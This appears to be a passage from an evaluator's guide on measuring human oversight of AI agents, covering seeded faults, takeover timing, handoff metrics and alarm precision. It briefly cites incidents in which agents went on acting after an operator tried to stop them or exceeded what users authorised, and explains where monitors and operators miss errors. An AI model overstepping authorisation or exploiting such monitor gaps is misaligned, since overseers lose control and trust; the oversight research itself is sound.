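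Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39%), but the rate depended heavily on the defect. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund error, while only one of 12 fixed a timetable program that merged back-to-back classes into one. An evaluator who used only the refund error would have concluded that people catch 75% of silent defects, compared with 8% using only the timetable error. A useful test needs several different faults, and its report should describe them.

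Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight:

- Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked, which the researchers measured by asking them.
- Behavioural oversight is what people visibly do to check, such as inspecting code, running tests and questioning the agent.
- Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the defect.

Participants often checked the agent's work without fixing the defect. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did some checking beyond the compulsory check, but many of these checks were generic, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases they examined a risk that was relevant to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 of these 35 cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects without a targeted test. Someone counting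 tests and questions would have seen active oversight in 92% of cases, although more than half of the defects survived.

Confidence was no better as a guide. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they missed (79%). Ratings of thoroughness were somewhat more useful for comparing one person's checks, but differences between people's ratings showed little about who had checked more. The 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough, on average, for the one they caught.

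Participants wore glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded their heart rate and breathing. Heart rate and breathing did not distinguish caught defects from missed ones. Some gaze measures seemed to, but the differences disappeared or reversed among the 16 people who caught one defect and missed another. Typing speed and mouse movement did not distinguish them either, but pauses in typing did. People went without typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it. A system that treated keyboard activity as a sign of attention could therefore underestimate the attention of people who were reading carefully.

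The clearest difference was in how long participants spent on each task. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. They presumably spent some of the extra time repairing the defect after finding it, so requiring a minimum review time would not necessarily produce the same result.

Surveys have the same weakness as confidence ratings. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of the software practitioners surveyed believed that they read permission requests carefully, but the survey had no planted requests to check this against. Knowing about the danger does not seem to help much. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those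 who knew of none. The difference remained after adjusting for how much each person used agents.

### What happens after a failure

The order of tasks in *Looks Fine to Me* also mattered. Participants resolved a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. That single success may have restored their trust in the agent. The evidence is thin because the 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive. Across all the tasks, people did about equally well before and after they met a visible failure.

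After participants saw the results of their first three solutions, their success rate with silent defects rose from 28% to 51% on the next three. They were no more likely to run extra checks, but their checks were better targeted. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but people also check more thoroughly when they discover the purpose of a test. One participant did so after seeing the results, which they said suggested "there might be a trap in the questions".

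Both results affect how an evaluator should space seeded faults. After an operator catches one and learns that it was planted, the evaluator should allow at least a few minutes of ordinary work before planting another, and should keep results from after the first catch separate. The participants also saw the tasks as low-stakes exercises, and the tasks were short, so the 39% applies to those six defects and is not a general rate for developers.

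### Finding errors in an agent's record

A person who returns to finished work has to find errors in a trace, the record of what the agent did and why. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, whose agent operates a web browser and shows its steps as text and screenshots.

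In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it instead. Three of the six people noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. Participants complained that the traces were long and repetitive, which made them hard to resume following after doing something else.

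The second study tested three kinds of summary. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, compared with 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the designs, so these percentages are only roughly comparable. The participants' explanations are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable, and a flowchart gives that impression without showing how the agent carried out each step.

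For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the list of requirements and assumptions into the full trace, with links to the evidence. Participants who caught a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 with the ordinary trace. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new version and 73% with the ordinary trace, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. Judging by the published averages, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. But those who missed an error were more confident with the new version, at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6, and an operator who is more confident in a wrong answer is less likely to check it again.

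These participants knew they had to judge whether each answer was right, and half of the answers in the third study were wrong. They still missed 11 of 24 with each display. Someone checking an agent that is usually right would have less reason to look for errors and would probably miss more.

### How many faults to plant

A perfect score on a few faults proves little. Suppose an evaluator wants to show, with 95% confidence, that an operator misses fewer than 10% of faults. An operator who misses exactly 10% catches each one with probability 0.9, and catches n in a row with probability 0.9ⁿ. The evaluator needs enough faults to make that run of luck unlikely:

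0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 = 28.4

An operator has to catch 29 problems in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that they miss fewer than 10%. With 28, an operator who misses 10% would still get a perfect score slightly more than 5% of the time. If the evaluator allows some misses, the test has to include more problems.

| Miss rate to rule out | Faults needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
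|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The evaluator has to choose a column in advance, because adding more faults each time the operator misses one gives a weak operator extra chances to pass.

The shortest test also fails many good operators. Someone who misses only 5% of faults has about a 23% chance of catching all 29 and passing. With 61 faults and up to two misses allowed, that chance rises to about 41%.

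Detecting a decline requires even more faults. An evaluator would need about 106 faults early in sessions and another 106 late in them to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 17% to 5%, like the one in Anthropic's trial.

Reaching these numbers takes a long time because faults must be kept rare. If an operator answers 100 requests a day and one in 100 is a seeded fault, 29 faults take 29 working days. The evaluator could instead test 29 operators once each in one day, but a perfect score would then apply only to the average operator, and one who approves everything could go unnoticed. Anthropic's design has the same limit, since giving each tester one command produces a good estimate for the group but almost no information about any individual.

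The arithmetic also holds only if each fault is an independent trial. Catching twenty-nine versions of the same suspicious deletion shows only that the operator recognises suspicious deletions. An operator who has just caught one fault will also be watching for the next. Spreading the faults over several weeks of normal work helps with both problems and makes the test part of the routine monitoring of a live deployment.

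## Timing the takeover and judging its quality

A seeded fault shows whether an operator notices a problem, but the evaluator also needs to know how long the operator takes to gain control and how well they handle the problem. Researchers have studied these two questions most thoroughly in automated driving, where the car signals the driver to take over when its system reaches its limits.

### When the clock starts and stops

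The international standard ISO 21959 defines takeover time as the interval from the car's request to the start of manual driving. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that researchers interpret "the start of manual driving" in two ways. Some measure to the first physical sign that the driver is re-engaging, such as a hand on the wheel. Others measure to the first deliberate input, usually a turn of the wheel by more than 2 degrees or a press of the brake pedal by more than 10%. Liang and colleagues prefer deliberate input, partly because the time people take to reach for the controls varies little between situations and the reaching may be mostly reflex.

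Drivers can take over the controls before they look at the road. In the simulator study *How Does Approaching a Lead Vehicle and Monitoring Request Affect Drivers’ Takeover Performance?*, drivers took over by pressing a key. Without an earlier warning to watch the road, between 17.9% and 25.6% pressed the key before looking up, so for a moment neither the driver nor the car was monitoring the road. With an earlier warning, fewer than 2.6% did this.

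The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) describes a trial with 97 people in two simulators. One site measured takeover time until the driver used the wheel or pedals, and the other until the driver said "Ready to drive". People using a phone often took over quickly because they kept using it while starting to drive. Judged on takeover time alone, they would score better than someone who put down a magazine first.

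A takeover appears to last longer when timing stops at a later point. In *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024) measured how long driving took to settle in two simulator experiments and reviewed earlier work on the same question. In *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues summarise road studies, including one of where drivers look. The results below come from different drivers and situations, so only the broad pattern is meaningful.

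| Where the clock stops | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Driver takes control | 2.72 seconds, the average of many study means | Liang and colleagues |
| Speed and weaving settle | 8 to 10 seconds | Gruden and colleagues |
| Driver says "stable" | Means of 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds in three studies | Gruden and colleagues |
| Driver watches the road as much as in manual driving | At least 15 seconds | Bazilinskyy and colleagues |
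| Driver keeps properly to the lane | More than five minutes for about a quarter of drivers in one study | Gruden and colleagues |

An agent's operator goes through similar stages. Opening the notification corresponds to putting a hand on the wheel, and sending a command that addresses the problem is the first deliberate input. Performance is stable once the operator understands the state of the work and can continue it without making new mistakes. Summer Yue sent OpenClaw several deliberate commands within three minutes, but she had no control until she reached her computer. An evaluator who logs each stage separately can see which stages take the most time.

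The choice of when to start the clock matters just as much. Suppose an agent begins deleting the wrong files at 2:00, the error appears in its log at once, an alert arrives at 2:10 and the operator stops the agent at 2:11. The takeover lasted one minute from the alert but 11 minutes from the first sign. The one-minute figure measures how quickly the operator responds to alerts, but the 11-minute figure should be compared with the time budget.

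### How long drivers take

Liang and colleagues take their main figures from a 2019 meta-analysis of 520 takeover cases by Zhang and colleagues. Mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an average of 2.72 seconds. The average is a poor guide to any particular situation because the range is so wide. Liang and colleagues identify 23 factors that affect takeover time.

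Dense traffic clearly slows takeovers. In one experiment, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds on average to take over in light traffic and 3.52 in dense traffic. Response time also depends on the type of alert. People watching a video took 2.42 seconds to respond to a visual alert and 1.88 when the alert also vibrated. Bazilinskyy and colleagues report that drivers also respond faster when the situation is urgent and when they aren't holding a device, while age has no consistent effect.

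Drivers also take over more slowly when they have more time to respond. In one study that Liang and colleagues cite, mean takeover time rose from 2.05 seconds with a 5-second time budget to 2.60 seconds with a 10-second budget. An evaluator therefore cannot measure a person's takeover time once and apply it to every situation. A faster response is also not necessarily better, because drivers under severe time pressure tend to overreact. Beyond a certain point, extra time stops helping, and a driver may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

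Liang and colleagues compared takeover times with the time budgets recommended in ten studies. Drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to take over, and the recommended budgets left them a margin of another 6 seconds to deal with the situation. A budget that covered only the average takeover would be less than a third of the recommended length.

### Simulators and real cars

Drivers seem to respond faster in real cars than in simulators. Liang and colleagues calculated a mean response time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, less than half the 2.72 seconds in the research literature. The drivers and situations also differed, so the simulators may not account for the whole gap. Bazilinskyy and colleagues also cite a road study in which people responded faster than in a simulator, and others in which people got faster over several rides.

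Drivers may also perform better after a takeover in a real car than in a simulator. In *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022), 17 Volvo employees played a game while their car appeared to drive itself on a test track. A second driver in the back was actually steering. After either 4.5 or 14 minutes, the car asked them to take over, and they then had to steer between cones. Nobody crashed, and they began steering at least as early as when they had been driving all along, but they drove slightly faster and accelerated a little harder. Simulator studies had found larger after-effects, but usually at more than 100 km/h instead of about 70, and with less time between the request and the hazard. Pipkorn and colleagues could not tell whether the real car or the easier timing explained the smaller after-effects.

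Evaluators can test takeovers of AI agents in a copy of a live system with invented data, but response times measured there may not match those at work. Repeating a few of the tests during ordinary work would show how large the difference is.

### Takeovers that nobody requested

Many real takeovers happen without a takeover request, so they can't be timed from one. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied ordinary journeys in cars that steer and control their speed while the driver supervises. Their dataset contains 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers. They analysed the 6,206 in which the driver stayed in lane or kept following the car ahead, leaving out planned turns, lane changes and stops at traffic lights.

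They used the moment the system switched off as time zero, and measured when the driver first braked or steered relative to it:

lead time = time the system switched off − time of the driver's first action

Lead time is positive when the driver acted first, which happened in 65.6% of takeovers that involved braking or steering, though the median lead was only 0.08 seconds. The measure gives the order of events but not a reaction time, because the recordings cannot show when the driver first saw a problem, and there may not have been one. For *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla users, who also took over because the car's behaviour embarrassed them or because they enjoyed driving.

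Agent logs have the same ambiguity. An entry that reads "operator took control" usually records when the software changed state, which may be some time after the operator started trying to take over. With a seeded fault, the evaluator knows exactly when the problem became visible and can time the takeover from there. For a real incident, two reviewers can separately mark the first sign of the problem in the log, and the evaluator should report how often they disagree. When Wang and Zhou had people relabel the driving context in 325 of their clips, the new labels matched the old ones only 79.4% of the time.

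Danger often kept growing after the driver took over. Wang and Zhou measured danger by time to collision, the gap to the car ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases, the gap was still closing when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it.

This happens because braking takes effect gradually. If s is the gap, c the closing speed and b how much harder the driver's car is braking than the car ahead, then

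rate of change of time to collision = −1 + s × b / c²

Time to collision starts to rise only once b, the driver's deceleration relative to the car ahead, exceeds c²/s, where c is the closing speed and s is the gap. With a 30-metre gap closing at 6 metres per second, the driver has to brake more than 1.2 m/s² harder than the car ahead. In takeovers that involved braking, time to collision was lowest, on average, about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. This doesn't show that taking over made things worse, since nobody knows what the car would have done if the driver hadn't intervened.

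Harm from an agent can also outlast the operator's stop command, so the evaluator should keep counting it until it ends.

### Judging the quality of a takeover

Takeover time is a poor substitute for takeover quality. Pipkorn and colleagues note that a driver who takes over slowly may still drive well if they then respond quickly and suitably. Even so, researchers often measure only the time. In *Towards Standardized Metrics for Measuring Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) rejected 21 of 107 candidate papers because those papers had no objective measure of quality.

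There is no standard measure for takeovers. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators in use, and some of them conflict. For example, a driver can keep the time to collision long by braking abruptly, but this is uncomfortable and may be dangerous for the car behind. An evaluator therefore needs several measures, and most of those used in driving have a rough equivalent for agents.

| Question | Measure in driving | Measure for an agent |
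|---|---|---|
| Did the person understand the problem? | Whether the driver slows down for roadworks | Correct diagnosis |
| How much danger or damage was there? | Shortest time to collision | Harm during the delay |
| Did the person overreact? | Hardest braking | Work lost |
| Did the person control things well afterwards? | Weaving and lane departures | New errors made by the operator |
| When was everything back to normal? | Time until driving settles | State restored |

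The evaluator can score diagnosis by asking the operator to name the fault before revealing it. Harm during the delay is all the damage the agent does between the first sign of the fault and the end of its actions. Work lost is good work that the operator discards or has to repeat, and new errors are faults that appear after the operator steps in. To measure state restored, the evaluator compares the system with a correct copy and records the share of affected items that the operator put right and how long this took.

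Suppose an agent is updating prices in an online shop and starts putting the decimal point in the wrong place. One operator stops it after 15 seconds, when 10 prices are wrong, but assumes the whole run is bad and restores last night's backup. This throws away 600 correct prices and the day's orders. A second operator takes 45 seconds to stop it, by which time 30 prices are wrong, but sees what has happened and corrects those 30, which is a much better result despite the slower takeover.

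The operator's understanding is the hardest part of a takeover to observe. Driving researchers often measure it with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, in which they freeze the simulator and ask the driver what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. This method suits agents well because a test system is easy to pause. The evaluator might ask the operator what the agent did last, which of its actions were wrong and what it would do if allowed to continue. Pausing interrupts the takeover, so the evaluator should measure takeover time in separate tests.

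Some parts of control return sooner than others. *Getting the Driver back into the Loop* reports that drivers can steady a car within a few seconds in simple traffic, but tactical decisions benefit from a longer handover. A test for agents should therefore continue after the agent has stopped, to see what the operator chooses to restore.

### Handoff measures for financial agents

In a handoff, the agent itself asks a person to take over. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a standard way of documenting what an agent may do and how well its controls work. For agents that handle a whole task and ask for help when uncertain, they consider the handoff the point where the risk lies, and they list six things to measure. An evaluator could define them as follows:

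- Trigger accuracy: whether the agent hands over when it should and only then. This takes two numbers. Suppose a trading agent has to escalate every alert about a restricted security, and 20 of its 500 alerts are of this kind. If it escalates 30 alerts, including 18 of those 20, the agent's hit rate is 90% and its notification precision is 60%.
- Time to acknowledgment: the time from the agent's request until the operator confirms having seen it. Clicking "acknowledge" does not prove that anyone has read the request.
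- Time to competent control: the time from the request until the operator is handling the task correctly. The evaluator has to set the criterion in advance, for example that the operator has named the problem, taken a correct first step and made no error in the next five minutes.
- Information transferred: how much of what the operator needs to know actually reaches them. The evaluator can list the essential facts, such as what the agent has finished, what it has left half done and why it stopped, and then count how many the operator can state. Counting the facts in the agent's message would measure only what it sent.
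- State preservation: whether the work survives the handoff intact. The evaluator compares files, open transactions and logs before and after, and checks that the operator can continue from the same point.
- Actions taken during the delay: everything the agent does between its request and the operator taking control. An agent that should wait ought to score zero, and scripts that it has already started count against it.

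A reviewer can acknowledge an alert long before taking competent control of the agent. In OpenAI's September incident, a reviewer acknowledged the alert quickly, but the run continued for more than two hours. A company that tracked only acknowledgments would have recorded this as a prompt response.

Hsu and colleagues also recommend testing handoffs in which the person is late, since an agent that waits safely for 10 seconds may not do so for an hour. Their paper is a working draft for comment, and they have not yet tried the scheme on real deployments. They set no pass marks for the six measures, so each organisation has to derive its own from the time budget and the potential harm.

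### Why the mean misleads

Most people take over fairly quickly, but a few take much longer. Wang and Zhou cite a study of non-urgent takeovers in which times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. A mean hides the slow responses, which are the most likely to exceed the time budget.

In an invented example, an evaluator runs 20 tests, each with a different operator and a time budget of 60 seconds from the alert. The evaluator ends each test after 300 seconds. Eighteen operators stop the agent, after 12, 14, 15, 17, 18, 20, 21, 22, 24, 25, 27, 29, 32, 36, 41, 48, 75 and 140 seconds. The other two never respond.

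| Treatment of the two who never responded | Mean | Median | 95th percentile | Share over 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 34 s | 24.5 s | 140 s | 11% |
| Count them as 300 s | 61 s | 26 s | 300 s | 20% |
| Treat them as censored | Unknown | 26 s | Over 300 s | 20% |

Leaving out the two operators who had not stopped the agent when the test ended at 300 seconds gives a mean of 34 seconds. This is well under the 60-second budget, even though one operator in five failed to stop the agent in time. Counting the two omitted operators as 300 seconds gives a mean of 61 seconds, but this figure depends on the length of the test. If the tests had lasted 600 seconds, the mean would have been 91.

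The evaluator should treat the two results as censored observations, because these people would have taken more than 300 seconds but it isn't known how much more. That is enough to calculate the median and the share over budget, and to show that the 95th percentile is more than 300 seconds. The report should include these three figures and the number of people who never responded. The median describes a typical takeover, the 95th percentile describes a slow one, and the share over budget estimates how often the arrangement fails.

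These estimates are rough because they come from only 20 tests. The 95% confidence interval for the share of takeovers over budget is about 6% to 44%. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of takeovers exceed the budget would require 59 tests with no late responses, the same number as for missed faults.

Censoring needs more care when tests end at different times. Suppose that in 10 tests, six operators respond within 30 seconds. At that point the test system crashes in two of the other four tests. Of the two operators still under observation, one responds before 60 seconds. The Kaplan–Meier method works out the share still waiting in steps:

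share still waiting at 60 seconds = 4/10 × 1/2 = 20%

An estimated 80% therefore respond within 60 seconds. Leaving out the crashed tests would give 7 out of 8, or 88%, and counting them as failures would give 70%.

Wang and Zhou used this method to estimate how soon drivers resolved a closing conflict. They observed a resolution in 1,021 of the 2,031 cases (50%). In another 806 cases the recording stopped being useful, mostly because the system lost track of the car ahead, and 204 conflicts were unresolved after five seconds. Using Kaplan–Meier, they estimated that drivers resolved 75.5% of conflicts within five seconds. This estimate assumes that the cases that dropped out would have gone much like the rest. Wang and Zhou warn that this may be wrong, because a car that leaves the lane ends the conflict but also disappears from the data.

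The same caution applies to agents. An evaluator can fairly censor a test because of a crash unrelated to the operator, but not because of irreversible harm. If the agent empties the account before the operator responds, the evaluator should record a failed takeover.

Evaluators should also check formulas for response times against the slowest people. The nuclear formula for estimating late responses uses a median and a spread, σ. If driving times follow the distribution the formula assumes, the standard deviations tabulated by Liang and colleagues imply a σ between about 0.26 and 0.56. With the invented data's median of 26 seconds and a σ of 0.5, the formula predicts that about 5% of operators would take over 60 seconds and fewer than one in a million would take over 300. In the invented data, 20% took over 60 seconds, and two out of 20 took over 300. Evaluators should separately estimate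 how often people are away from their desks, because these people are not just slow responders.

### What carries over from driving to agents

The methods carry over to AI agents better than the numbers do. In any task, the measured takeover time depends on where the clock starts and stops, a fast takeover can be a bad one, and a few slow people can matter more than the average. The effect of practice probably carries over too, so an operator's fifth test is likely to overstate their ability. Sound and vibration alerts should help people near their device, but not someone who has left it in another room.

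The 2.72-second figure for drivers does not carry over to people supervising agents. A driver is already at the controls, can see the road and has practised the manual task for years. An agent's operator may be in a meeting, may need to read a long log first and may never have done the agent's task by hand. Just finding the error can take minutes, as it did in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study.

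After taking over, drivers mostly have to regain a feel for the car and awareness of the traffic, and their mistakes show up quickly as weaving or hard braking. But an operator who misunderstands what an agent has done may not find out until a customer complains a week later. Tests of takeover quality for agents therefore have to track the work for much longer than the 30 seconds of manual driving in the Department for Transport trial.

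Many agents can be paused, which gives their operators an advantage over a driver on a motorway, who cannot safely stop and has to understand the situation while controlling the car. If an operator can pause an agent safely, only the pause has to be quick, and diagnosis and repair can take as long as necessary. For such an agent, the evaluator should compare the time to a safe pause with the time budget and judge everything after the pause mainly on quality.

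## Choosing when the agent should notify or ask

An agent can notify its operator and carry on, or ask for approval and wait. If it only notifies, a dangerous action goes ahead when the operator ignores the message. Asking prevents this unless the operator approves the action, but it also stops harmless work until somebody answers. In both cases the designer has to decide how suspicious an action must look before the agent contacts the operator. A low threshold brings more dangerous actions to the operator's attention, but also many harmless ones.

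### Rare dangers and false alarms

Notification precision depends on the base rate b (the share of the agent's actions that are dangerous), the detector's hit rate h, and its false-alarm rate f (the share of harmless actions that it flags).

precision = b × h / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, of which 2 are dangerous, and its detector has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. On average, the detector flags 1.8 dangerous actions and about 20 of the 998 harmless ones, so the operator gets about 22 notifications, of which 8% are real. If the false-alarm rate falls to 0.2%, the operator gets about 4 notifications, of which 47% are real. Raising the hit rate to 100% while keeping the false-alarm rate at 2% would increase the share of real notifications only from 8% to 9%.

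The same detector can look far better in a test. If half the test actions are dangerous, a detector with a 90% hit rate and a 2% false-alarm rate has a precision of 98%. An evaluator given a precision figure by a supplier should ask for the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, then recalculate precision using the base rate of the actual deployment. That base rate is hard to measure. If 2 in every 1,000 actions are dangerous, about one in seven random samples of 1,000 actions would contain no dangerous ones.

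### When a less sensitive detector protects better

A correct notification prevents harm only if the operator responds to it properly, so the detector's hit rate is just half of the calculation:

protection = detector's hit rate × chance that the person acts correctly on a real notification

The noisy detector from the example catches 90% of dangerous actions with 8% precision. A stricter detector that catches only 75% of them but has a false-alarm rate of 0.2% would have 43% precision. If the operator acts correctly on 50% of the real notifications from the noisy detector and 80% of those from the strict one, the noisy detector protects against 45% of dangerous actions and the strict one against 60%.

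The strict detector is better only if the operator acts correctly on its notifications of real problems more than 1.2 times as often as on the noisy detector's, since the noisy one catches 90% of problems and the strict one 75% (90 / 75 = 1.2). If each notification takes a few seconds to check and the operator gets 95% of them right with either detector, the noisy one protects against 86% of problems and the strict one against 71%.

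Real detectors involve the same trade-off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for the two stages of auto mode's reviewing model. The quick first stage, which errs on the side of blocking, flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff and missed 6.6% of 52 real cases in which the agent exceeded what the user had authorised. A slower second stage rechecks the actions flagged by the first. With both stages, false alarms fell to 0.4% but misses rose to 17%. The table applies these rates to the invented agent with 2 dangerous actions in 1,000.

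| Detector | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Notifications per 1,000 actions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 90% | 2% | 22 | 8% |
| Noisy, with fewer false alarms | 90% | 0.2% | 4 | 47% |
| Strict | 75% | 0.2% | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| Auto mode, first stage only | 93.4% | 8.5% | 87 | 2% |
| Auto mode, both stages | 83% | 0.4% | 6 | 29% |

If every flag went to a person, using both stages would protect better than using the first alone, provided the person acted correctly at least 13% more often with 6 notifications than with 87. That seems likely, but the 17% miss rate is based on about nine missed actions, and the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

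Most of these flags never reach the user, because auto mode sends the refusal back to the agent with an instruction to find a safer way. It involves the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, so a false alarm usually just makes the agent retry once. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the reviewing model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated "Clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the history of shared code. A designer could make doubt about consent a separate reason to ask the user, who can usually settle it in a few seconds.

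The evaluator can measure the operator's half of the calculation by planting faults among the detector's ordinary notifications. The planted faults also have to be rare, because even one a day would raise the noisy detector's apparent precision from 8% to 12%, and that of the version with fewer false alarms from 47% to 58%.

### How people respond as precision falls

Psychologists have tested this mostly with students who do one task while alarms go off about another. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (1995), Getty, Swets and colleagues paid participants bonuses for accuracy on a tracking task and for responding quickly to warnings. Responses were fast when the warnings' precision was high and mostly slow when it was low. At precisions in between, responses split into a fast group and a slow group. The change came between 39% precision, when most responses were still fast,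 and 25%.

People also answer fewer alarms when more of them are false. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students answered a share of alarms roughly equal to the share that were true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% answered all of the alarms or none.

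Probability matching is a poor strategy when nothing distinguishes a true alarm from a false one. If 25% of alarms are true, someone who answers a random 25% of them catches only 25% of the real problems, and most of their responses still go to false alarms.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested a wider range of precision in four experiments with 256 people. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant, where they calculated orders while an alarm system checked the quality of each container. The alarm system always had an 80% hit rate and a 40% false-alarm rate. Only the share of bad containers changed, from roughly 5 to 80%, which raised precision from 10% to 90%.

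In the first experiment, participants could not check whether an alarm was true. By the second half of the session, they answered about 16% of alarms when only 10% of them were true (10% precision), and nearly all of them at 70% and 90% precision. Of the 35 people who worked at 50% precision or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms. This was sensible, because a right decision gained two points and a wrong one lost two, and at 10% precision a person who ignores every alarm is right 90% of the time. An operator who ignores an agent's notifications may be responding just as reasonably to a badly set threshold, in which case telling them to be more careful will do little.

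The second experiment let participants check each alarm against reliable data, which took about eight seconds. Hardly anyone ignored alarms any more. Even at 10% precision, most people checked nearly all of them and made the right decision about 98% of the time. At 70% precision, they often acted on the alarm without checking and were right only 82% of the time. Nearly doubling the time a check took made little difference, but when a third task was added, 3 of 12 participants ignored more than 90% of alarms at 10% precision.

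These results suggest that an agent's notification should include the evidence needed to judge it, such as the list of files the agent is about to delete. Low precision may be tolerable when checking is quick and the operator has little else to do. But the participants worked for less than half an hour after training, and their checks always gave the right answer, whereas checking an agent's work can take minutes and still lead to the wrong conclusion. At precisions of 50% or less, participants also completed fewer orders when they could check alarms (about 61 per block) than when they could not (75).

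### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Intensive-care staff have worked with imprecise alarms for years. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (2026) puts the number of alarms at about 820 per adult patient per day, or one every 105 seconds. The review *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) cites estimates that between 72% and 99% of intensive-care alarms require no intervention.

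An alarm can be correct without requiring action. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* (Lu, Kuo and colleagues, 2024) cites data in which 70.8% of alarms were valid and 15.3% were false. A monitor may correctly report a drop in heart rate that corrects itself within seconds. Likewise, an agent's detector may correctly identify a command that deletes files when the user wanted them deleted. Anyone who reports notification precision therefore has to say whether it is the share of notifications in which the detector was correct or the share in which the person needed to act. The second measure is more useful here because operators learn from experience how often notifications require action.

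*Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017) used 551 hours of video of care in a children's hospital. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study*, the monitors gave 11,745 alarms, of which 50 were actionable. That is a precision of 0.4%, or one actionable alarm every 11 hours. The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes, but only 1.2 minutes for alarms that signalled a lethal heart rhythm, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. The nurses were evidently still listening and sorting alarms by how serious they sounded, which works only as long as the dangerous ones sound different.

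The recordings cannot show that false alarms caused the slow responses, because nurses also have other work and know which patients are at risk. An earlier video study, *Association between exposure to non-actionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015), found slower responses when there had been more nonactionable alarms in the preceding two hours. In the 2017 study, response time also rose by 15% with each hour of the shift, and the researchers suspected that fatigue built up over the long term mattered more than the alarms of the last few hours. If the same applies to people supervising agents, a one-day test of a new threshold will miss much of its effect.

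Hospitals have tried to cut alarms, with mixed results. In one study that Ferreira and colleagues reviewed, widening the limits for heart rate and breathing by about 15% removed up to 43% of nonactionable alarms. In another, the total number of alarms rose after staff adjusted the limits to individual patients. A meta-analysis they cite found only a small overall effect, and few studies measured what happened to patients. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, combined new default settings with staff training in one intensive care unit and concluded that this was not enough to reduce alarm fatigue. Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, found it uncertain whether improvements last.

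One of the stronger tests is a randomised crossover trial, *Evaluation of two SpO2 alarm strategies during automated FiO2 control*, in which 21 newborn babies each spent time under both tight and loose alarm limits for blood oxygen. The loose limits cut oxygen alarms by 69%, from a median of 5.2 an hour to 1.6, and the babies spent no more time at dangerously high or low levels. However, a machine was adjusting their oxygen supply automatically and may have corrected many problems without a nurse. The trial therefore supports loosening the notification threshold mainly for agents that reliably correct their own small errors.

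Another method is to wait briefly before sounding the alarm. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimates that a 10-second delay would remove at most 42% of low-oxygen alarms, and that combining the delay with a slightly lower limit would remove at most 55%. A similar delay could suppress notifications about errors that an agent fixes at its next step. But whenever the problem was real, the operator would have 10 fewer seconds to respond.

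### A model in which more oversight is less safe

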